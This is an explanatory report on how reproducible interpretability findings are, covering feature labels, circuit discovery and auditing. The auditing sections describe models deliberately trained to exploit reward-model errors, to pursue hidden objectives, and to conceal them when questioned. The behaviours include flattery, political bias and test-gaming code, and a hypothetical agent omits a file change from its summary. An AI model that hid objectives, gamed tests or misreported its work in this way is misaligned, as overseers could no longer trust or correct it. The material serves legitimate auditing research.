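New text is most useful when an analyst writes it to distinguish between competing labels. In the SAGE system, language-model agents propose several labels for a feature, write texts to test them, and then accept, revise or reject each label based on the feature's activations. Neuronpedia labeled one Qwen feature as negative contractions with "n't". The agents found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and concluded that it responds to "can't". For a Gemma feature related to locks in computer code, they tested "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, which ruled out the ordinary meaning of "lock".

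Testing a label by writing text that fits it mostly catches labels that are too broad. A label that is too narrow can pass easily, because any text that fits it also fits the wider pattern. The successful sentence about films contained "Hates" three times, so the feature might also respond to that word outside film titles. An analyst would need to test the word in other settings. In monitoring, someone who trusts a label that is too narrow may not realise what else can trigger an alert.

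### From a label to a charge of misalignment

The passages that activate a feature most strongly might all come from spy novels in which characters lie to protect secrets. One analyst might label the feature "deception", another "fiction about lying" and a third "secrecy". All three labels fit the passages and would get similar detection scores on similar text. But if the feature became active while the model was working as an agent, only "deception" would suggest that the model itself is being deceptive.

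The analysts can settle at least part of this dispute with texts for which the labels make different predictions.

| New text | "Deception" | "Fiction about lying" | "Secrecy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer falsely tells a shop that he has paid his bill | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A boy in a story falsely boasts that he caught a whale | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A memo asks staff to keep a product launch confidential | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

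They should use many texts of each kind, since a single one might activate the feature for an unrelated reason.

If the analysts choose the label "deception", it is still ambiguous, because the feature may be active when the model detects deception in its input or only when the model itself deceives. A model summarising a fraud trial, for example, has to represent deception without deceiving anyone. To separate these possibilities, the analysts need cases in which the model acts. They could compare transcripts where an agent was informed of a file change but left it out of its summary with transcripts where a faulty tool failed to report the change to the agent. If the feature is equally active in both, it may respond to the missing information or to something else the transcripts share. An auditor would then have no good reason to treat it as a sign of intent.

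Analysts can test what a feature does by steering, which means raising or suppressing the feature while the model runs. If the feature contributes to the agent's concealment, suppressing it should make the agent mention the change more often, and suppressing unrelated features by a similar amount should not. A feature for fiction should affect the stories the model writes and have little effect on its work summaries. Steering alone may not show whether "deception" or "secrecy" is the better name, because suppressing either could make the agent more open. The analysts would then have to return to texts like the confidential memo.

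Evidence about what activates a feature can also be a poor guide to its effects. He et al. scored their labels separately on how well they described what activates a feature and how it influences the model's output. Nine-tenths of the way through Gemma 2 9B, the activation score was above 80%, but the influence score was lower than at any of the other four depths they tested.

Han and colleagues point out that different labelling models often describe the same feature differently. Language models wrote the labels in their work and in the other labelling experiments described here, so the results do not measure how often two people would choose the same name. People who read only the top passages would have the same difficulty with the spy novels.

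Some disputes over a feature's name could remain after every test. Two labels, such as "concealment" and "discretion", might predict the same activations and the same steering effects on every text that anyone tries. Analysts who chose different labels would then agree on every measurement, but their reports would still give readers very different ideas of the model.

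## Circuit discovery under different defensible settings

An auditor who has labelled a model's features may still want to know how the model gets from its input to a particular output. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections behind that output. They find circuits by intervening on the model, so a circuit gives better evidence of what information the model uses than a probe does. But there are many defensible ways to intervene, and they often lead to different circuits.

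### How a circuit is found

Much of the research uses GPT-2 small and a sentence-completion task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one MLP, which processes each token separately. Each of these components can read what earlier components have added to the residual stream, and a connection from an earlier component to a later one is called an edge.

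To find out whether a component matters, an analyst runs the model three times:

1. She runs it on the original prompt and records the activations.
2. She runs it on a corrupted prompt with the same form but three different names, so that no name is repeated and neither of the first two is the right answer.
3. She runs the original prompt again, but replaces the component's activation with the one from the corrupted run.

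She then measures how much the output changed. A common measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If the difference falls sharply, the component was helping the model choose "Mary".

An algorithm called ACDC tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. If replacing an edge changes the output by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it, and the edges that remain are the circuit. Testing every edge is slow, so many analysts instead use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect all at once.

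Finally, the analyst tests the circuit by replacing everything outside it. Its faithfulness score is

100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

If the full model favours "Mary" by 3.0 and the circuit alone favours it by 2.6, the score is 87%.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons or autoencoder features |
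| What to intervene on | Whole components, single edges or complete paths |
| Replacement value | Zeros, random noise, an average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those where the part should matter |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one |
| What to replace | The circuit or everything outside it |
| Metric | Logit difference, accuracy, or the distance between two output distributions |
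| Threshold | How small an effect must be before the edge is dropped |

The first six choices come from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) singles out the threshold and the feature dictionary as arbitrary choices that strongly affect the result.

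### One circuit with many scores

Even when analysts agree on the circuit, they can disagree about how good it is. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand in 2023 and reported a score of 87%. They replaced whole components with average activations and distinguished between token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by replacing edges instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations at every position, and some combinations of settings gave scores below zero, so the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

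The score even depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives a score of 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 150%)/2, or 112.5%. Percentages for single prompts become extreme when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, and some in this test reached tens of thousands of percent.

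Some of these choices have a right answer. An analyst who describes a circuit as a set of edges should test only those edges, not every connection that leaves the same components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested one set of edges in Pythia-1.4B both ways. The model got about 12% of examples right when they kept only those edges, and about 97% when they kept all the outgoing connections from the same components.

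Other choices change which question the analyst is answering. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one edge only for the position of each token. If the analyst replaces that edge's signal with zeros, the model loses the positions, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. If she uses the signal from another prompt, the edge doesn't count, because the positions are the same in every prompt and nothing changes. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit found with zeros as the truth and concluded that three search algorithms made mistakes, but all three were perfect when judged against the circuit found with signals from another prompt. Two analysts can settle this kind of dispute by including the replacement value in the question.

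### New circuits from small changes

Analysts who agree on every setting can still find different circuits if they use different prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Whether an edge near the threshold is included in the circuit may therefore depend on which prompts the analyst used.

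To see what this does to whole circuits, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with repeats, from the original one, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Averaged over three tasks and three models, the overlap was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. Drawing with repeats leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts each time, which is like using a smaller dataset, so an analyst who collects a full new set should probably expect an overlap nearer 0.8. The circuits varied more in two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 than in GPT-2 small.

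Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On a task where Llama has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one configuration gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each reproduced the model's answer on about 80% of the prompts, so an analyst would have had little reason to prefer either. The lowest overlap on IOI was 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because a careful analyst would have rejected all the IOI circuits. They had at most 12 edges and failed to match the model on at least 69% of prompts.

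Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct. Larger datasets and exact measurements might remove some of the instability.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

This problem does not arise in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and enumerated the candidate explanations. They found several incompatible explanations that met the criteria perfectly.

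An invented network shows how this can happen with XOR. It has two inputs, A and B, which are each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, A − B)
h₂ = max(0, B − A)
h₃ = max(0, A + B)
h₄ = max(0, A + B − 1)

Its output is ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄, and it answers "true" if the output is above ¼.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output from h₁ and h₂ alone | Output from h₃ and h₄ alone | Full output |
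|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One analyst sets h₃ and h₄ to zero and still gets the right answer for all four inputs. She reports that the network detects A without B, or B without A. Her colleague sets h₁ and h₂ to zero and also gets four right answers. He reports that the network counts the true inputs and cancels the result if there are two. Their circuits are the same size, make no errors and share no hidden units.

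The analyst can also interpret her own circuit in more than one way. If she takes an active unit to mean "true", h₁ computes "A and not B". If she takes an inactive unit to mean "true", h₁ computes "if A then B", h₂ computes "if B then A", and the network answers "true" unless both hold. Both interpretations fit every activation in the table.

The researchers found several circuits for one behaviour and several interpretations of one circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network carries it out. More than one algorithm passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. According to Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

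A stricter test can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If the two analysts of the invented network each removed their own circuit, they would find that the network still works, and could agree that it computes its output in two ways at once. That test would not help them choose between the two readings of h₁. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. An auditor who only needs to predict the network's output could accept this, but it would not help one who has to report which steps the network took.

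### From circuits to an auditor's statement

Two different circuits might still lead an auditor to report the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often the conclusion changes, using a multiverse analysis of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Every option in the analysis came from published code, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

Seven choices, with two to seven options each, gave 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. More than half of these (8,279) produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 gave a result.

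Mahale modelled the conclusions on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed program converted each circuit into a statement about where in the model it mainly lies and how widely it is spread, so no person or language model could add variation by describing the same circuit differently. The table shows the share of the 7,561 circuits that led to each statement.

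| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The modal share is 41.1%, and the flip rate is 73.2%. The two most common statements contradict each other, because one attributes the behaviour to a broad set of components in the early layers and the other to a few components in the late layers. The program also produced other versions of each statement, some simpler and some more detailed. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, had a flip rate of 39.5%.

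The circuits had little in common, with a median overlap of 4%. But their sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model, and a circuit of 10 edges can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000. Given how many circuits there were of each size, about 47% of all pairs were too different in size to overlap by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained. The median is therefore weak evidence about how much circuits of similar size overlap.

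### Which choices changed the statement

Mahale next calculated how often two specifications would still disagree if everyone made the same choice on one point.

| Choice made the same for everyone | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
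| Seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on a metric helps most, but the other six choices can still differ, and some of them strongly affect the circuit's size. The combination of replacement method and corrupted prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in size, and the metric for less than 1%. The 59.4% figure also mostly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed. About 77% of the pairs that shared a metric shared this one, because it almost always yielded a circuit, while the other three metrics failed to in 63% to 78% of cases.

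The seed matters far less here than for sparse autoencoders, because nothing was trained and the seed only selected the prompts. The 73.1% figure means that analysts would gain almost nothing by agreeing on a seed. It doesn't measure how often changing only the seed changes the statement, because two specifications with the same seed usually differ in most other ways. The finding is compatible with the instability that Méloux and colleagues saw when they resampled prompts, since a circuit can lose many edges and still lie mainly in the early layers.

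The size of the circuit mattered more than any of the seven choices. Mahale removed the effect of size by dropping it from the statement, which left only "early", "middle" or "late", and by comparing only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. Some flips remained because circuits of equal size can still lie in different parts of the model.

This 27.1% averages over two very different situations. With the full statement, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs disagreed at every size up to 2,000 edges, and none did at 5,000 or 10,000. The agreement among large circuits means little, because random selections of at least 1,000 edges touch every component and so also all lead to a single statement. About two-thirds of the circuits behind the most common statement had 10,000 edges. Among circuits of up to 200 edges, where random selections do vary, discovered circuits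 disagreed less often than random ones (45% compared with 73% at 10 edges). These small discovered circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but an analyst who found one couldn't count on a second analyst to agree.

### Limits of the circuit multiverse

The study is a single-author preprint covering one task in one small model from 2019. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, but had not run the replication when the preprint appeared on 12 August 2026. Larger models have more places where a circuit could be, and Mahale does not claim to know whether their flip rate would be higher or lower.

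The 73.2% rate also applies to two analysts who choose at random from the specifications that produced a circuit. Real analysts would agree more often because they share habits. An analyst whose settings yielded no circuit would probably adjust them and try again, and nobody knows what the discarded specifications would have shown after those adjustments. On the other hand, the grid leaves out some defensible options because it includes only methods available in one software library.

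Some of the measured disagreement is not structural in this report's sense. Miller and colleagues showed that using different replacement values can amount to asking different questions, and a precise question would specify which value to use. But standardising the replacement method alone lowers the flip rate by only about three percentage points, so differences in replacement method can't explain most of the disagreement.

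### Many circuits, one mechanism

Perhaps the strongest objection is that different circuits may be partial descriptions of one mechanism. If a model has several redundant routes to the same result, a search algorithm has to keep some and drop others, and a small difference in the data can determine which ones it keeps. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to predict D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed set. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

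The circuits looked different, but the differences had little effect on what they did. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap averaged 0.37 between frequency bands and only 0.39 between repeated searches in the same band. The researchers started with the edges common to all conditions and added those found only for one band. Accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. They also replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another band. In every model except the smallest, the output matched the replacement at least 94% of the time.

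They then checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers that either copied an answer from the prompt or recalled a memorised one, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits that worked across bands.

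If several circuits implement one mechanism, analysts could look for the part they share, but they have to decide how many circuits must contain an edge. In all models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, but in the largest model, edges found in all five retained only 14% of it. Parekh proposes keeping only edges that survive every configuration. The 14% result suggests that such a strict rule could discard edges the model needs, although Parekh applies it to a different kind of graph.

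### How far per-example agreement answers the objection

Mahale replies that the IOI circuits can't be interchangeable because they succeed on different examples. Two circuits agreed on whether an example came out right or wrong 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares this with chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracy alone. With p = 0.603 and c = 0.597, κ is 0.015. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

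This shows that the circuits do not all behave alike, but it is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on size. If a right answer means preferring the correct one of two names, as is usual for this task, then 51% is about chance, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses. Kappa was below 0.05 at every size, including for the 95% circuits, which are a fairer test. But the 95% circuits could differ only on the few examples they got wrong, and some of those errors may come from the activations that replaced the rest of the model. Kappa would also be near zero if circuits with different seeds were scored on different prompts.

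The same calculation applies to the copying circuits. Makou and colleagues report that, in models above 70 million parameters, pairs of these circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, and two circuits this accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples if their errors were independent. So circuits that passed strong tests for a shared mechanism apparently agreed on individual examples little more than chance would predict. A kappa near zero therefore can't rule out a shared mechanism on the IOI task. Applying the transfer and replacement tests to the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid would be more informative.

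The copying results also don't show that Mahale's circuits share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words in the prompts. Mahale varied the replacement method, metric and threshold as well, and included circuits that barely perform the task. Redundancy could explain much of the disagreement among accurate circuits, but it can't make a circuit that performs at chance equivalent to an accurate one.

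The statements in Mahale's study fail even if the objection is correct. If a circuit in the early layers and one in the late layers implement the same mechanism, neither "early" nor "late" describes its location well. A statement about what the components do may be more stable. In the copying task, the known mechanism has two steps. Some attention heads record which token came before each position, and others use that record to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism appeared in every condition, so two analysts could have described it the same way even though their lists of edges differed.

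## Independent teams studying the same model or task

Most of the evidence about probes, features and circuits comes from single teams that varied their own choices, as Mahale did with circuits. Such work shows how much a finding can change, but not how much independent teams would disagree in practice. A many-analysts study could measure that disagreement, but none of those researchers ran one. The closest substitutes are a contest in which four teams audited one model, a benchmark in which an AI agent audits the same models many times, and a published dispute over how small networks learn to combine permutations.

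### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an auditing game run at Anthropic. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams, who knew nothing about the training, tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five too, as well as new ones described in a prompt, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. The researchers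 also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

Each team had to explain an odd habit of the model, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to the supposed errors and identified more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was an invented document. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could query the model only through an API. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the supposed errors.

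| Team | Access | How it made the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Prompts that start the model's answer for it, then an autoencoder feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no autoencoders | Prompts that start the model's answer for it, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
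| 4 | API only | Never made it | Over 14 | Over 70 |

### Why the game is not a many-analysts study

If we treat the game as a many-analysts study anyway, the modal share is 75% and the flip rate is 50%, since three of the six pairs of teams disagree. But all three disagreements are between a team that had the training data and the one team that did not, so the 50% doesn't measure how often teams with equal access would disagree.

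Teams 1 and 2 also began as a single team. On the first day, one member in New York found the invented documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others, who were in California, were awake. The organisers then put that member and anyone who had seen the solution in one team, and everyone else in another. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest member of a larger group, and comparing it with team 2's 31 hours gives only weak evidence of how much two typical teams would differ.

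The game differed from a many-analysts study mainly because it had a right answer, which the successful teams could confirm. The invented documents describe the supposed errors outright, so auditors who found a few could search the data for the rest or ask the model to list them. The passages that activated the "reward-model bias" feature included these documents, so nobody had to decide whether an ambiguous feature deserved that label. The game tested whether teams could find decisive evidence, whereas team A and team B in the concealment dispute have to interpret inconclusive evidence.

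The game still provides some evidence of convergence, because the three successful teams reached the same answer by different routes. Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. Team 2 collected strange behaviours, then found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, and continued its investigation from that feature. Team 3 had the model continue the phrase "I should remember not to mention", and some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study.

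However, three successes are a small sample. If only 37% of comparable teams could solve the problem, all three would still succeed 5% of the time (0.37³), even counting teams 1 and 2 as separate. Marks and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from four teams of different sizes and backgrounds.

Team 4's failure shows how access can determine which explanations an auditor can rule out. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but could not rule out that the model's developers had trained each odd habit directly. The other teams could have done so by checking the training data, which contained no demonstrations of some of the habits. Better questions might also have helped team 4, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name.

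### Choices that made the answer easier or harder to find

The three teams agreed, but their analysis choices affected how quickly they could find the answer. Team 1's researcher examined the features active on the full stop at the end of the test sentence and went through almost 200 before reaching the relevant one. That feature would have appeared much sooner among those active on the word "behaviors". An auditor who stopped after 100 features could have reported, without making a mistake, that the autoencoder contained nothing of interest.

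The autoencoder's training text mattered too. During the game, teams trained autoencoders on a mixture of all the data they had received, 96.6% of it general text and the rest from later stages of training. Marks and colleagues found afterwards that training on the general text alone gave better features for the supposed errors. This surprised them, and they could only guess at the reason.

They also found that the auditors could have succeeded without looking inside the model. A search of the training data for texts similar to the same test sentence, using a small, unrelated language model that compares texts by meaning, ranked one of the invented documents 20th. Team 1's success is therefore weaker evidence for autoencoders than it first appeared. In other tests, autoencoders did better than this kind of search. For example, when the input was a recipe with inappropriate chocolate, the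 relevant features were active, but a search for similar texts usually failed to find the documents.

### A second copy of the model

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the auditing game's model using Llama 3.3 70B and the same invented documents (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They did not repeat the game, so the replication provides no new evidence about whether teams agree. It does show how much an audit method's success can depend on which model is audited.

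Two methods that had worked on the original failed on the copy. One makes the model write the user's next message, and it revealed information about the supposed errors in 1.2% of samples from the original. The other makes the model continue a text about "the assistant", and it did so in 11.4%. On the copy, both rates were close to zero. The copy had a different base model and different training, including its training in concealment, so it's hard to tell which difference was responsible.

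The researchers also found a feature that was active both when the copy exploited a supposed error and when it read the invented documents. They used a public autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. In the unmodified Llama, the feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, with some activity on machine learning text. An auditor relying on a label based on ordinary text could easily have overlooked it. The researchers knew what they were looking for and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

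### One automated auditor, sixteen attempts

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right.

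The repeated runs show how often an auditor would contradict itself. One model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The table shows how many runs found it with different tools, and the resulting flip rate between runs.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 13% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 | 53% |
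| A language model that describes activations in words | 14 of 16 | 23% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 15 of 16 | 13% |

Two runs of the same agent on the same model were slightly more likely to differ than to agree when the agent had the autoencoder. Without it, they usually agreed because both missed the behaviour. The last column understates the disagreement between reports, because two runs that missed the behaviour count as agreeing even if their guesses were entirely different.

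Some runs failed because the agent misinterpreted good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier conversations described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. In another case, the autoencoder features that turned up related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The model's hidden behaviour was to write code that just returned the expected test results, but the agent asked general questions about programming and missed it. These count as mistakes because the researchers had planted the behaviours themselves, and without that knowledge nobody could have been sure that "sycophancy" was the wrong name.

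Sheshadri and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the convergence in the auditing game extends to other models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training to conceal it, but in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from example conversations and had stronger concealment training. The model in the auditing game also learned from documents, so it may have been an unusually easy target.

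AuditBench falls short of a many-analysts study because 16 runs of one agent share blind spots, much as AI analysts of ordinary datasets do. It also scores each run against a known answer. A real audit has no known answer, so researchers would have to compare the auditors' conclusions with each other.

### Two explanations of one small network

Two teams gave different explanations of how a small network carries out a mathematical task involving permutations. Each explanation makes sense on its own, and a triangle is enough to illustrate how they differ.

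The corners of an equilateral triangle are numbered 1, 2 and 3. A permutation is a rule for rearranging them, and there are six: one leaves the corners in place, three swap two corners, and two rotate all three, one in each direction. Applying one permutation and then another always has the same effect as applying one of the six. Mathematicians call such a set a group. Let x⋆y be the permutation that has the same effect as applying y and then x. The network receives x and y and must output x⋆y.

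The networks in the dispute had one hidden layer and mostly worked with the 120 permutations of five objects. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU. The network combines the neurons' outputs into a score for each candidate answer z and outputs the candidate with the highest score.

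Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network multiplies matrices. Every rearrangement of the triangle is a rotation or reflection of the plane, so a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(x) can represent it, and

ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(x⋆y)

A set of matrices with this property is a representation of the group, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z. It scores z by the trace of the final matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If z is correct, the final matrix leaves everything in place, so its trace is 2, the highest possible value.

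*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task with the same type of network and concluded that the network tracks where individual objects go. Of the six permutations, those that leave corner 1 in place form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Those that move corner 1 to position 2 form another set of the same size, as do those that move it to position 3. These sets are cosets of the subgroup.

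A neuron can use cosets to test whether x⋆y moves corner 1 to position 3. Suppose y moves corner 1 to position k, and x moves whatever is at position j to position 3. Then x⋆y moves corner 1 to position 3 only if j = k. A neuron that adds j and −k gets zero in that case. If the sum is positive, the neuron activates and raises the scores of candidate answers that move corner 1 somewhere else. A second neuron with the signs reversed handles negative sums. With a test for each corner and each position, the network can identify the right answer by elimination.

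Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. The vast majority of the neurons were nearly constant on each coset of some subgroup, a pattern the matrix explanation does not predict. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even.

Much of the evidence for the matrix explanation also fitted the other team's explanation. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the network's scores were correlated with the trace, but this could not show which explanation was right, as the triangle example illustrates. Suppose x and y both leave the corners where they are, so the right answer does too.

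| Candidate answer | Corners it puts in the right place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the corners alone | 3 | 2 |
| Swap any two corners | 1 | 0 |
| Rotate in either direction | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always one less than the number of corners in the right place, so a network that counted those corners would produce scores that correlate perfectly with the trace, even if it never multiplied a matrix.

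### An account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. The connection is that the matrices permute a small set of arrows. In the triangle, these arrows run from the centre to the three corners, and every rotation or reflection moves each arrow onto one of the three. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. In their account, the score for a candidate z is

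−Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

where b and b′ each run over all the arrows and a is a fixed direction. The term a · ρ(y)b′ is the height, measured along a, of the corner to which y moves b′. The term b · ρ(x)a is the height of the corner that x moves to b. If these are the same corner, x⋆y moves b′ to b and the difference is zero, just as in the coset test. The heights of the corners play the role of the numbers j and k. The heights also come from the matrices, so each neuron fits the first team's description as well.

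For example, suppose the arrows have length 1 and the corners have heights 1, 0 and −1. If x and y leave the corners in place, the right answer scores 2. Swapping corners 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, scores 0.5, and the other three candidates score −1. The right answer therefore scores 1.5 more than the next-best candidates. In this formula, changing x and y only changes which candidate gets which score, so this margin is the same for all 36 pairs of inputs.

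This account also explained a result that had puzzled the first team. Permutations of five objects have two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five arrows for the common representation and ten for the rare one. The network needs a neuron for each pair of arrows, so the common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

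### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Stander and colleagues tested their coset explanation by altering the network, for instance by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which improved its performance as they expected. Wu and colleagues tried the same alterations on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The coset explanation can't apply there, because that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero. The results still went in the same direction, so passing these tests was only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

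Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which measures how much of a network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its score for the right answer exceeds its scores for the others.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, in a way that could change the answer.
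4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get these right.

If the idealised network's lead is 1.5 and the real network could differ by at most 1, the real network is guaranteed to give the right answer. If the difference could be as large as 2, the real network may still be right, but the explanation doesn't prove it. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy and take less time than trying every input.

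They applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. Checking with the ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds per network and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The comparison did not include the matrix explanation on its own, which never specified how ReLU neurons would multiply matrices.

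The 50.4% average combines two very different groups of networks. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but almost nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that 55 networks fitted their account, with an average guarantee of 91.7%, and these account for essentially all of the overall average (0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4%). In the 45 that did not fit, the direction a varied between neurons or some pairs of arrows were missing, and the researchers do not claim to understand how those networks work.

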